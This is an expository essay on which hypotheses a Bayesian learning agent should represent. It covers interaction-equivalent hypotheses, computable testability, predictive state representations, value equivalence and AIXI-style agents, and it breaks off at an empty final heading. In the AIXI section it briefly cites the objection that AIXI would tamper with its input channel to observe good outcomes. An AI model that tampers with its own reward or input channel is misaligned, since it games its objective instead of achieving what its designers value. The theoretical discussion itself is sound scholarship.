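# Testability as the criterion for which hypotheses an agent should represent

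## What it means for an agent to test a hypothesis

A learning agent acts on its environment, observes what follows and uses those observations to choose later actions. Before its first observation, it needs hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. A Bayesian agent also needs a prior, which assigns a starting probability to each hypothesis. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so the agent can never come to believe it, even if it is true. Every prior assigns zero to some conceivable environments, because there are uncountably many of them and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

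Under the testability criterion, an agent should represent a hypothesis only if some possible interaction with the environment could give evidence for or against it. How much the criterion excludes depends on what counts as evidence and on whether a computer must be able to carry out the test.

### The agent and its hypotheses

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$, which may include a reward. The history $h_t = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_to_t$ is the list of all actions and observations so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns each history into probabilities for the next action. A hypothesis $\nu$ is a rule that turns each history and next action into probabilities for the next observation, written $\nu(o \mid h, a)$. In the thesis's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, the observations are camera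 and sensor readings, and the history is the complete log. The formalism places the agent outside its environment, which fits a chess program well but a robot only roughly, since the robot's circuits are part of the world it is trying to learn about.

A hypothesis gives no probabilities to actions, which come from the policy. So the probability of the observations in a history, given the actions in it, is a product with one factor per step:

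$$L_\nu(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k).$$

This is the likelihood of $\nu$. A Bayesian agent starts with weights $w(\nu)$ that add up to 1, and after the history $h$ it multiplies each weight by the likelihood and rescales:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,L_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,L_{\nu'}(h)}.$$

The agent's forecast for the next observation is the Bayesian mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts under the current weights, $\xi(o \mid h,a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(o \mid h,a)$. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) notes that the policy $\pi$ does not appear in the update. The policy affects what the agent observes, but two agents with the same prior and the same history must end up with the same weights, whatever their reasons for acting.

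If an observation had probability zero under a hypothesis, the weight of that hypothesis drops to zero. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, therefore presents Bayesian learning as a generalization of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation. Usually the weight changes less drastically, and an observation confirms a hypothesis if it raises the weight and disconfirms it if it lowers the weight. The standard guarantee of success assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses in the prior. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states a version for an observer who only watches, in which the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. An agent that acts has a weaker guarantee, because it learns what its own policy leads to but may stay permanently wrong about actions it never takes.

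Evidence for a hypothesis is always evidence against some rival, and intuition is a poor guide to which hypothesis an observation supports. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two possible worlds. One contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The other contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is a black raven. The chance of that is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second. The draw therefore favours the second world by nearly ten to one, so here a black raven is evidence against the hypothesis that all ravens are black.

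### Hypotheses that no interaction can separate

Dividing the update rule for one hypothesis by the rule for another removes the common denominator and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\nu' \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\nu')} \cdot \frac{L_\nu(h)}{L_{\nu'}(h)}.$$

The agent can learn about $\nu$ relative to $\nu'$ only through the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. Two hypotheses are interaction-equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all observations under every course of action, so that $L_\nu(h) = L_{\nu'}(h)$ for every history $h$. The ratio is then 1 on every history that can occur under either hypothesis, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds whatever experiments the agent runs and however long it runs them. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) uses essentially this definition for environments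 with hidden states, and *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) calls the same relation global observational equivalence.

If an agent merges two equivalent hypotheses by deleting $\nu'$ and adding its weight to $\nu$, its predictions stay the same at every later step, because $w(\nu)L_\nu + w(\nu')L_{\nu'} = (w(\nu)+w(\nu'))L_\nu$. This is probably the cleanest argument for the testability criterion, but it depends on keeping the weight. An agent that deleted $\nu'$ without transferring its weight to $\nu$ would change its odds between $\nu$ and the other hypotheses.

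Agreeing under every course of action is a much stronger condition than agreeing under everything the agent in fact does. Murjani and Patel prove that when an agent follows one fixed policy, the odds also stay fixed if two hypotheses agree only on the histories that policy can produce. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their example is a small maze with two actions. Waiting yields "left" or "right" with equal chance. Running to the end of the corridor also yields "left" or "right", but the cue hypothesis predicts that the result repeats the first observation, while the blind hypothesis predicts another fair coin toss. An agent that only waits keeps its original odds, but a single run changes them. If the agent saw "left" while waiting and then "right" at the end of the corridor, the likelihoods are $\tfrac12 \times 0 = 0$ for the cue hypothesis and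 $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$ for the blind one, which refutes the cue hypothesis. A second "left" would have given $\tfrac12$ against $\tfrac14$, doubling the odds in favour of the cue hypothesis.

They also describe a freight planner who avoids a lane for one period after each late delivery on it. His records will never show whether lateness carries over into the next period, however many years they cover, because he never ships on the lane in that period. Sending one shipment straight after a late delivery would test the belief behind his rule. Both pairs of hypotheses meet the testability criterion, because the agent could run the missing experiment but has not.

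Armstrong gives an example of a difference that an agent cannot test. An agent chooses once between two actions, each with two equally likely outcomes. In one environment, a separate coin toss determines the outcome of each action. In the other, a single toss at the start determines both, so the outcome of one action reveals what the other would have produced. The agent sees only one outcome, and its probabilities are the same in both environments, so the two are interaction-equivalent. Two agents who shared the same chance events but took different actions could tell the environments apart by comparing outcomes over many runs. For a lone agent, the environments differ only in what would have happened had it acted otherwise, so a Bayesian update leaves their relative probability unchanged.

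### Three strengths of the criterion

The weakest form of the criterion requires only that the outcomes of some interaction have different probabilities under the hypothesis and under a rival. A hypothesis can meet this requirement even if the agent can get very little evidence about it. Suppose a coin melts after one toss, and the rival hypotheses put its chance of heads at 0.5 and 0.6. If the toss lands heads, the odds in favor of the 0.6 hypothesis rise by a factor of 1.2, and the agent can get no further evidence.

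A middle form of testability requires that some method reaches the truth, where a method is any rule that turns histories into verdicts. The strong form requires the method to be computable, meaning a computer program could carry it out.

"Reaches the truth" can be defined precisely in several ways. The definitions below come from *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995). The inquirer in that paper watches an endless stream of data and does not act. For an agent, the stream is the history that its policy brings about. A method reads longer and longer opening stretches of the stream, and after each one it answers "true" or "false" or gives no answer. The examples concern a lamp that flashes red or green once a second forever.

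| Sense | What the method must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable with certainty | Announce "true" at some finite time if the hypothesis is true, and never if it is false | Red shows at least once |
| Refutable with certainty | Announce "false" at some finite time if the hypothesis is false, and never if it is true | Red never shows |
| Decidable with certainty | Announce the right verdict at some finite time in either case | Red shows within the first five flashes |
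| Verifiable in the limit | Settle on "true" for good if the hypothesis is true, and not otherwise | Red shows only finitely often |
| Refutable in the limit | Settle on "false" for good if the hypothesis is false, and not otherwise | Red shows infinitely often |
| Decidable in the limit | Settle on the right verdict for good in either case | Red shows exactly once |

The last example is the easiest introduction to the limiting senses. One method answers "false" until the first red flash, "true" after it, and "false" permanently if a second one comes. It changes its verdict at most twice and always ends with the right one, but after the first red flash its user can't know that "true" is final. For "red shows only finitely often", a method can answer "true" after every green flash and "false" after every red one. If red ever stops, the verdict stays at "true". If red keeps coming back, the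 verdict keeps returning to "false" and never settles, so the method verifies the hypothesis in the limit but does not decide it.

Kelly and Schulte insist that a method must succeed on every possible stream. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because a method for one known stream could print the right answer without looking at the data. They link refutation with certainty to a "naively Popperian" picture of science, and they credit Charles Sanders Peirce, Hans Reichenbach, Hilary Putnam and E. M. Gold with the aim of settling on the truth without ever being sure of it.

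The lamp examples also differ in completeness. A complete hypothesis gives a prediction, or a probability, for every observation. "Red never shows" is complete because it determines every flash, while "red shows at least once" is incomplete because it constrains the stream but leaves most of it open. The rule $\nu$ defined earlier is always complete, but a set of such rules can serve as an incomplete hypothesis, and the word "hypothesis" covers both. Each stream makes the lamp hypotheses either true or false, whereas "the coin is fair" excludes no finite run of tosses. No method can therefore refute it with certainty, so success has to mean success with high probability or with probability 1.

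### What a computer can work out

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite program and has unlimited time and memory. A function is computable if some Turing machine finishes on every input and outputs the function's value.

Many programs never finish, and no program can determine in every case which ones these are. This is the halting problem. For the proof, suppose a program $H$ always outputs correctly whether a given program stops when run on its own text. Then a programmer could write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on any program it receives, runs forever if the output is "stops", and stops if the output is "never stops". When $D$ runs on its own text, it stops exactly when $H$ outputs that it will not, so $H$ is wrong about $D$.

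Theorists still study what would follow if such answers were available, and they call the imagined device that supplies them an oracle. A halting oracle correctly reports whether any given program ever stops. The weaker arbitration oracle reports the yes-or-no output of any program that stops, but may give either answer for a program that does not.

A program can approximate some functions that no program can compute. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce, for each input, a sequence of estimates that never goes down and converges to the right value. An example is the function that equals 1 for programs that stop and 0 for the rest. Each estimate starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the program stops when run. The estimates eventually reach the right value, but however long an estimate has stayed at 0, it may still change. A function is limit-computable if the estimates converge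 to the right value but may move in either direction. The function that equals 1 for programs that never stop is an example, since its estimates start at 1 and may have to fall to 0.

With these notions the strong form of the criterion comes apart from the middle one. Let the hypothesis be that the lamp's $n$th flash is red exactly when the $n$th program stops. A method in the loose sense refutes this with certainty by comparing each flash with the correct answer. No computable method can do so, because, as Kelly and Schulte prove, computable refutation of a complete hypothesis requires computable predictions whenever the possible observations at each step are finite in number. (With infinitely many possible observations the requirement fails.)

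Computability also underlies the best-known attempt at a prior broad enough for any learner. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. For a string of observations $x$, the Solomonoff prior is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, which can run every program, and $p$ ranges over the binary programs that make $U$ print something beginning with $x$, excluding any that extend a shorter such program. Each program contributes $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length in bits, so $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$'s output begins with $x$ when its input bits are fair coin tosses. Up to the choice of weights, $M$ is also a Bayesian mixture over all lower semicomputable hypotheses, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. For an agent that acts, the programs also take its actions as input.

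Sterkenburg explains why the mixture $M$ includes more than the computable hypotheses. No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, but a program can list all those that are approximable from below, and the mixture of everything on that list is also on it. However, some of the programs for these hypotheses stop producing output partway, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than 1. The agent also doesn't get a usable forecasting program. Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg's version of the argument takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. $M$ avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable. Its values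 are lower semicomputable, and its forecasts for the next observation are only limit-computable.

The Solomonoff prior includes hypotheses that a program can approximate, while the testability criterion includes those that an agent can test. It is far from obvious that these are the same hypotheses. Sterkenburg repeats a quip by the statistician Schervish that limits on computation constrain statisticians but, as far as anyone knows, not nature.

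### From a theory of meaning to a rule for agents

The idea that an untestable difference is no real difference is much older than the theory of learning agents. Peirce wrote in 1878 that our conception of an object consists entirely of our conception of its conceivable practical effects. His example was a diamond that forms inside a cotton cushion and burns up before anything presses on it. At first he treated whether the diamond was hard as a question about how to arrange our language. By 1905 he held that it was hard, because of what would have happened if something had pressed on it. The testability criterion matches this later view, since it covers possible interactions as well as actual ones.

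In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick, developed a related idea into verificationism, the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of its verification and that a statement about the world with no such method is meaningless. Popper set out falsifiability in 1934 to separate science from everything else, and he thought that many unfalsifiable statements were meaningful.

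The forum essay *This Territory Does Not Exist* defends verificationism, arguing with some caveats that beliefs which do not constrain expectation are meaningless. Neil Tennant applied a similar idea to truth in a 2004 debate on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list about hypercomputers, imagined machines that compute what no Turing machine can. He suggested that if nobody could know that a device was a hypercomputer, there would be no fact of the matter about whether it was one. Jones (2004) quotes and answers him in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*. Chow (2004) took a milder position in the same debate, in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*. He wrote that if no experiment could distinguish between two physical theories even in principle, the choice between them has to rest on criteria less compelling than refutation by experiment.

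The testability criterion is closer to Chow's position than to Tennant's. It is advice about what to put in a prior. An agent can merge two interaction-equivalent hypotheses while its designers still believe that the difference between them is meaningful, and even that one of the two is true. Not all of the standard objections to verificationism therefore apply to the criterion.

The most famous objection to the verification principle is that it fails its own test, because it is neither a truth of logic nor something that observation could verify. This objection does not apply to a design rule, which does not claim to describe the world. The rule must instead be defended by showing that an agent that follows it loses nothing worth having.

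Another objection, which Carl Hempel raised in 1950, does carry over. Requiring conclusive verification excludes universal laws, requiring conclusive falsification excludes claims of existence, and either requirement excludes statements that mix "every" with "some". "Red shows infinitely often" is such a statement, because it means that after every flash some later flash is red. An agent restricted to hypotheses that can be refuted with certainty could not represent this one or the fair-coin hypothesis. To be plausible, the criterion has to allow success in the limit, or evidence that only shifts probabilities.

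Hempel also discussed adding an untestable clause to a testable statement. "Copper conducts electricity, and the Absolute is perfect" has testable consequences, so a lax criterion accepts the whole statement. The formal definition handles this case better than the philosophers' versions. The statement gives every observation the same probability with or without the clause, so the two forms are interaction-equivalent, and the agent keeps one hypothesis for both. The example suggests applying the criterion to differences between hypotheses rather than to each hypothesis separately.

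Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine famously argued that no statement can be tested alone, because a prediction may fail due to a faulty instrument or a false background assumption. A complete hypothesis largely avoids this problem because it includes the instrument, and a version with a faulty instrument is a separate hypothesis with its own likelihood. But if an incomplete hypothesis constrains a planet and not the telescope used to observe it, an observation through the telescope may not count against the hypothesis at all.

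## Differences no experiment can show: hidden states and a ship beyond the horizon

A light is on for about half of the seconds in an endless run, with no visible pattern. One model has a single state, in which the light is on with probability 0.5 each second, regardless of what happened before. Another model has two hidden states, A and B. The light is equally likely to start in either and never leaves it, but in both states it is on with probability 0.5 each second. Both models give every sequence of $n$ seconds the probability $2^{-n}$, so they are interaction-equivalent, and an agent that can only watch may merge them by adding their weights.

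Suppose an engineer now adds a button. In the two-state model, a press turns the light on with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B. In the one-state model, the probability is 0.5. The agent learns nothing from the first press, because the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is also 0.5. But under the two-state model the second press will probably repeat the result of the first, and the probability that both presses turn the light on is

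$$\tfrac12 (0.9)^2 + \tfrac12 (0.1)^2 = 0.41,$$

against 0.25 under the one-state model. The evidence then builds up quickly. If nine presses out of ten turn the light on, the likelihood ratio is about 20 to 1 for two states. If five do, it is about 165 to 1 for one state.

So whether the two models are equivalent depends on the list of actions considered. An agent that merged them before the button arrived has one forecast for a series of presses where it now needs two. If the agent could have built the button from parts within reach, then building and pressing it was always a possible course of action, and the two models were never equivalent if they covered that course. Merging them is a problem only when someone changes the agent's interface, for instance by attaching an arm to a robot that had none. A designer who expects such upgrades has some reason to keep hypotheses that the present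 agent can't test.

### Describing an environment by its experiments

The usual model of an environment with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, the probabilities that each action moves the environment from one state to another, and the probabilities of each observation. The agent never sees the state, so it keeps a belief, which is the probability of each state given the history.

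*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposes doing without the hidden states. It defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "press, on, press, on". The prediction for a test is the probability of the test's observations if the agent takes the test's actions. A predictive state representation replaces the belief with the predictions for a few well-chosen tests, from which the agent can work out the prediction for every other test.

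Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, derive the same idea from a single infinite matrix. It has a row for every history $h$ and a column for every test $t$, and the entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history:

$$D_{h,t} = p(t \mid h) = \frac{p(ht)}{p(h)}.$$

The row for the empty history determines all the others, because it contains both $p(ht)$ and $p(h)$. Two hypotheses are interaction-equivalent exactly when they generate the same matrix. Singh and his co-authors therefore treat the matrix as the system itself and a POMDP as one possible model of it.

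Here is a corner of the matrix for the light with its button, under the two-state model:

| Results of presses so far | Next press turns the light on | Next two presses both turn it on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| On | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Off | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| On, on | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The last column is always the middle one minus 0.09. Equivalently, the column for "on, on" is 0.91 times the column for "on" minus 0.09 times the column for "off". Every other column is also a weighted sum of those two. The matrix has infinitely many different rows, but its rank, the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums give all the others, is 2. Under the one-state model, every row is 0.50 and 0.25, and the rank is 1. Without the button, the two-state model also generates a matrix of rank 1, so its second state can't be detected from the matrix.

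Singh and colleagues call the rank the linear dimension of the system and the chosen columns its core tests. The rank is the number of predictions an agent has to keep up to date if it combines them only by weighted sums. Each test has an outcome vector, which lists its probability of success from each hidden state. The prediction after a history is the average of the vector's entries, weighted by the agent's belief in each state. With $k$ states, at most $k$ of these vectors are linearly independent, so the rank can't exceed the number of hidden states. For the light, "on" has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and "off" has (0.1, 0.9). Without the button, every vector is a multiple of (1, 1).

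A hidden-state model can therefore have more states than any experiment can justify. For some systems, though, no finite number of hidden states is enough. Singh and colleagues cite one such system, due to Herbert Jaeger, whose linear dimension is only 3. A prior restricted to finite POMDPs would exclude this environment even though an agent can test predictions about it, so applying the testability criterion sometimes means adding hypotheses as well as removing them.

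The rank can still be larger than the number of predictions an agent needs to remember. Littman and colleagues describe five states in a row. The action "float" moves the system one step left or right at random and always yields the observation 0. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost state and yields 1 if it was already there. The chance of seeing 1 on a reset is 1 right after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down towards 0.2. An agent can float any number of times in a row, so no fixed number of recent steps is enough to predict the result of the next reset. A linear representation needs five tests. But an agent that can use a nonlinear rule needs only two predictions, one for a reset now and one for a reset after one more float, because together they identify the place in the series.

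Researchers still merge histories this way. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) concerns programs that predict what a computer screen will show after a click. It treats two histories that led to the same screen as equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for the next screen under every action considered. This guarantees agreement for only one step. Comparing predictions one step ahead can miss later differences, as with the button, where the two models of the light agree on the first press but differ on the first two presses taken together.

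### Models that differ in causes or in what they are worth

Suppose a buzzer stands next to the light. Each is on half of the time, and in nine seconds out of ten they are either both on or both off. In one causal model, the light comes on at random and the buzzer matches it with probability 0.9. In the other, the buzzer sounds at random and the light matches it with probability 0.9. Both models give probability 0.45 to "both on", 0.45 to "both off" and 0.05 to each mismatch, so watching the light and buzzer can never favour one model over the other.

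An agent that can switch on the light by hand can tell the two models apart. If the light drives the buzzer, the buzzer sounds with probability 0.9. If the buzzer drives the light, switching on the light has no effect on the buzzer, which sounds with probability 0.5. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, $P(\text{buzz} \mid \text{do}(\text{light on}))$ is 0.9 in one model and 0.5 in the other, while the ordinary conditional probability $P(\text{buzz} \mid \text{light on})$ is 0.9 in both. If the buzzer sounds on nine of ten such trials, the odds shift by a factor of about 40 towards the model in which the light is the cause.

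Under the testability criterion, this causal difference is worth representing only if the agent has access to the switch. Even an intervention can't distinguish between Armstrong's environments with one or two coin tosses.

Designers can also merge models that experiments could tell apart. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined two models as value-equivalent when they agree on every calculation that the agent uses for planning. The basic calculation takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that scores states, and works out the expected reward of one step plus the discounted score of the state that follows:

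$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s \,\right].$$

Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. As the sets grow, fewer models are equivalent. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever a light comes on, and a dial nearby shows random digits that affect nothing. Models that differ only in how often the dial shows a 7 are value-equivalent for all scoring functions that don't depend on the dial. The agent could test the difference but would gain no reward from knowing the answer. If its designers later reward it for predicting the dial, the models are no longer value-equivalent. Value equivalence thus depends on the agent's goals, whereas interaction-equivalence depends only on its actions and observations.

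Interaction-equivalence isn't always the safer rule, even though it throws away less. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that it can throw away information essential to the agent's task. In the paper's example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, earning one reward for picking up a load at one end and another for delivering it at the other. It sees whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between, but not whether it is carrying anything. The load has no effect on what the robot will see next, so the predictive state leaves it out, and an agent that plans from the predictive state can't represent the task.

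Baisero and Amato show that, in general, a predictive state can represent a reward on hidden states as a weighted sum of its predictions only if that reward is a weighted sum of the tests' outcome vectors. For the light without a button, all of those vectors are multiples of (1, 1), so the predictive state can represent only rewards that are the same in both states. A designer who wanted to reward the agent for being in state A could not express that reward. They found that many standard test problems in a public collection violate the condition, and that even the best approximation of the reward could change the task catastrophically. To fix this, they add predictions of reward to the predictions of observations.

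Their robot doesn't observe its rewards while it works. If it did, the reward would be part of the observation and the load would affect a prediction. The view that predictions of experience are enough therefore assumes that whatever an agent values shows up in its experience at some point. Sutton even claimed in 2009 that all knowledge is predictive, according to *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

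### The ship beyond the horizon

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, presented a popular version of the testability idea in his 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent*. He argues that a belief should lead its holder to expect some experiences and not others, and should be dropped if it doesn't. His example is the old question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, meaning vibrations in the air, and another says no, meaning that nobody hears anything. Both expect the same readings from a recorder left in the forest, so they disagree only about the word "sound". A belief can be useful without being directly about experience. For example, someone who knows the height of a building and the strength of gravity can predict when they will hear a ball dropped from it hit the ground.

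His essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) warns against concluding that whatever cannot be seen does not exist. Suppose someone sends a photon towards one of the voids between clusters of galaxies. It travels at the speed of light, so nobody can catch up with it, and if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, it will eventually be unable to affect the sender. The same is true of a spaceship that sets out at nearly the speed of light for a very distant cluster. Its crew might found a colony there, but no message from the colony would ever reach us. Does the ship still exist once it can no longer affect us?

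Yudkowsky answers that the ship's survival follows from the general laws of physics and needs no separate evidence. Observers have tested those laws many times, and the laws contain no exception for matter that gets too far from Earth. Someone who thinks the ship vanishes has to add such an exception, which makes their theory more complicated. On this reading, simplicity under Occam's razor depends on the length of the laws and not on the number of things in the universe, so unseen ships do not make a universe less simple.

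Let $K$ be the hypothesis that things keep existing beyond the horizon and $V$ the hypothesis that they vanish there. The two are interaction-equivalent for an agent on Earth, so the evidence for physics raises the probability of both by the same factor and leaves their prior odds unchanged. In a Bayesian comparison, only simplicity favours $K$ over $V$. If $V$ needs a description 20 bits longer than $K$, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit gives odds of $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of $K$.

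The size of the penalty therefore matters, and it depends on the language in which the agent writes its hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in her interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and all the pixels go black, the AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black. In the language of physics this hypothesis is very contrived, because it singles out one camera in the universe. For an agent whose hypotheses describe its own stream of observations, "all pixels black" is a short phrase, so the exception adds very little to the penalty. "Things vanish once they can no longer affect my observations" probably adds little too. A prior that also penalizes computing time, such as the speed prior that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002,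 might even favor $V$, since a program that stops calculating the ship does less computation.

Whether $V$ is untestable also depends on how it is stated. If things vanish when they cross a horizon centred on Earth, an agent can test this by boarding the ship, although nobody on Earth will learn the result. Only the version in which things vanish when they pass out of the agent's own reach cannot be tested by any experiment the agent could perform.

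### Deciding whether to launch

Suppose an agent on Earth must decide whether to launch the ship. Launching uses up 1 unit of whatever the agent values, and neither hypothesis predicts any observable benefit. If the agent's goal is to collect observed rewards, its expected reward under any policy is the same whether $K$ or $V$ is true, so it can merge the two hypotheses without changing its choices. It won't launch unless someone on Earth rewards it for doing so.

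Now suppose the agent values the crew's future lives at 10 units if they go on living and 0 if they vanish. If it assigns probability $p$ to $K$, the expected gain from launching is $10p - 1$, so it should launch if $p$ is above 0.1. At odds of a million to one the decision is easy. But an agent that has merged $K$ and $V$ into one hypothesis no longer has a $p$, and it can't get one from its evidence.

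The designers can merge $K$ and $V$ and still have the agent always choose correctly. Because the odds between the two hypotheses never change, the designers can calculate the average value of a launch once, $10p - 1$, and attach it to the merged hypothesis as a fixed bonus. This moves the distinction from the agent's beliefs into its goals, and the designers still have to represent both hypotheses themselves to calculate the bonus.

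The standard model of an ideal learning agent has no room for such goals. This is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the version of the Solomonoff prior for agents that act, and the rewards arrive as part of its observations. In his essay *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen objects that AIXI would rather tamper with its input channel, so as to observe good things, than make good things happen. He changes one term in AIXI's formula. Since a program $q$ and the agent's actions settle everything that happens, he lets the utility function look at the program itself. In place of the rewards, a history with actions $a_{1:m}$ and observations $o_{1:m}$ contributes

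$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}} U(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-|q|}.$$

The sum runs over all programs that would have produced those observations, including one that continues to calculate the ship and one that deletes it, each with its own utility. This agent automatically distinguishes interaction-equivalent hypotheses. The difficulty is now in defining $U$, which requires a way to find the crew in the workings of an arbitrary program and evaluate how well they are doing.

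More recently, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to a large class of utility functions and proved that an optimal policy exists for each. They require these functions to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the far future make little difference to total utility. This rules out cases such as a launch that is worth $1 - 1/n$ in year $n$ and nothing if it never happens. Waiting one more year is always better than launching now, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

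They say their work subsumes earlier proposals, including Mennen's, but its utility functions take the history of actions and observations as their argument, so they can't refer to the crew directly. The fixed bonus shows how to get around this for an agent with a finite lifetime. We can define the utility of each complete history as the average of $U(q, a_{1:m})$ over the programs that fit it, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An agent that maximizes this average chooses exactly as Mennen's does. But the average depends on an uncomputable prior, so nobody could write it down in full.

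Wyeth and Hutter's framework does cover one kind of unobserved fact, which is what happens after the agent's observations stop. Some hypotheses in the prior give probabilities only up to a certain point. On one reading, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, and its designers have to decide how to value a history that ends. AIXI's usual sum of rewards counts nothing after the end. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives a reward of 2 half of the time and otherwise ends the interaction. If rewards count half as much at each further step, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. An agent that cared about what it left behind could value the ended histories differently. Wyeth and Hutter prefer to read the missing probability as ignorance, and they see no strong argument that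 it tends to match a real chance of death.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, goes further and changes what a hypothesis describes. Kosoy's complaint about models like AIXI is that people care about things they never see, such as the suffering of a stranger, while these agents can value only what they observe. In her theory a hypothesis describes the universe from outside, together with the outputs of all programs, and the agent looks for places in that universe where its own source code is running. A universe counts as running a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. (Hypotheses in this theory are sets of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set.)

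The agent's loss depends on which programs are running and on what they output. In this framework, caring about the crew means wanting the universe to run the computations that make up their lives. $K$ and $V$ differ on whether it runs them, so they remain distinct hypotheses even if the agent never observes the ship.

The theory has odd consequences for the launch. Kosoy accepts that a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing, and that the number of copies makes no difference. It seems to follow that simulating the voyage on Earth in enough detail would be as good as making it, and that the launch would achieve nothing if an identical crew already lived somewhere else. The theory also requires that running an additional program never makes matters worse, because the agent can't rule out that some finer description of the universe contains further programs. It can be certain that a program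 is running, but never that it isn't. If the agent wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program runs anyway. Such an agent can want the crew to flourish, but it can't prefer an empty ship to one whose crew suffers. Kosoy told Filan that this principle is the strangest and most controversial part of the theory and that she and Appel do not yet understand it well.

### The verificationist's reply

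A verificationist can answer that this machinery serves a preference about nothing. If "the crew are alive" and "the crew have vanished" lead the agent to expect the same experiences, they have the same content, and a wish for one over the other has no testable object. People do have such wishes, but a wish is no evidence that its object exists. On this view, someone who says they care about the crew really cares about what the launch expresses, how it feels to have done it, or something similar.

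Yudkowsky's later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* argues that a speaker can refer to the ship by following causal links backwards and then forwards. The speaker saw the shipyard, the shipyard built the ship, and the ship crossed the horizon. They know that the later links exist because they have seen the general law at work in other cases. The verificationist will point out that the last step assumes $K$, since every observed case of the law lies on this side of the horizon, where $V$ contains the same law.

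A better answer is to ask whose tests count. If any observer's tests count, the statement that the crew are alive is easy to test, because the crew can do it. If only the deciding agent's tests count, the reply applies to much more than ships. A parent who buys life insurance will never observe the payment, so on this strict view their concern for their children after their own death has no object either. Most parents would refuse a cheap pill that gave them a false memory of having bought the policy, even though it would give them the same peace of mind. Their refusal counts against a verificationist who says that peace of mind is what the parent wants.

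The reply is more convincing as a warning about how such agents decide. Enough shared evidence may bring two agents with different priors to agree about ordinary hypotheses, but not about $K$ and $V$. If one agent's prior penalizes only program length and the other's also penalizes running time, they may agree on every observation they ever make and still disagree about whether to launch the ship.

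## A coin said to be fair: testing hypotheses that give only probabilities

Every toss of a coin gives evidence for or against the hypothesis that it is fair, relative to some rival, whereas no observation bears on whether a ship survives beyond the horizon. Still, no finite number of tosses can refute the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If it is fair, 100 heads in a row has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, but so does every other sequence of 100 tosses. The heads count against fairness only because some rival hypothesis, such as that the coin has two heads, makes them far more probable.

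A rule that admitted only hypotheses refutable with certainty would exclude the fair coin and nearly every hypothesis that Bayesians use in practice, since a sensor with random noise, for example, may give any reading. Pomatto (2021) makes the same point about economic and political forecasts. If they give only probabilities, falsifying them takes a statistical test, because casual observation can't do it.

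### How fast the evidence builds up

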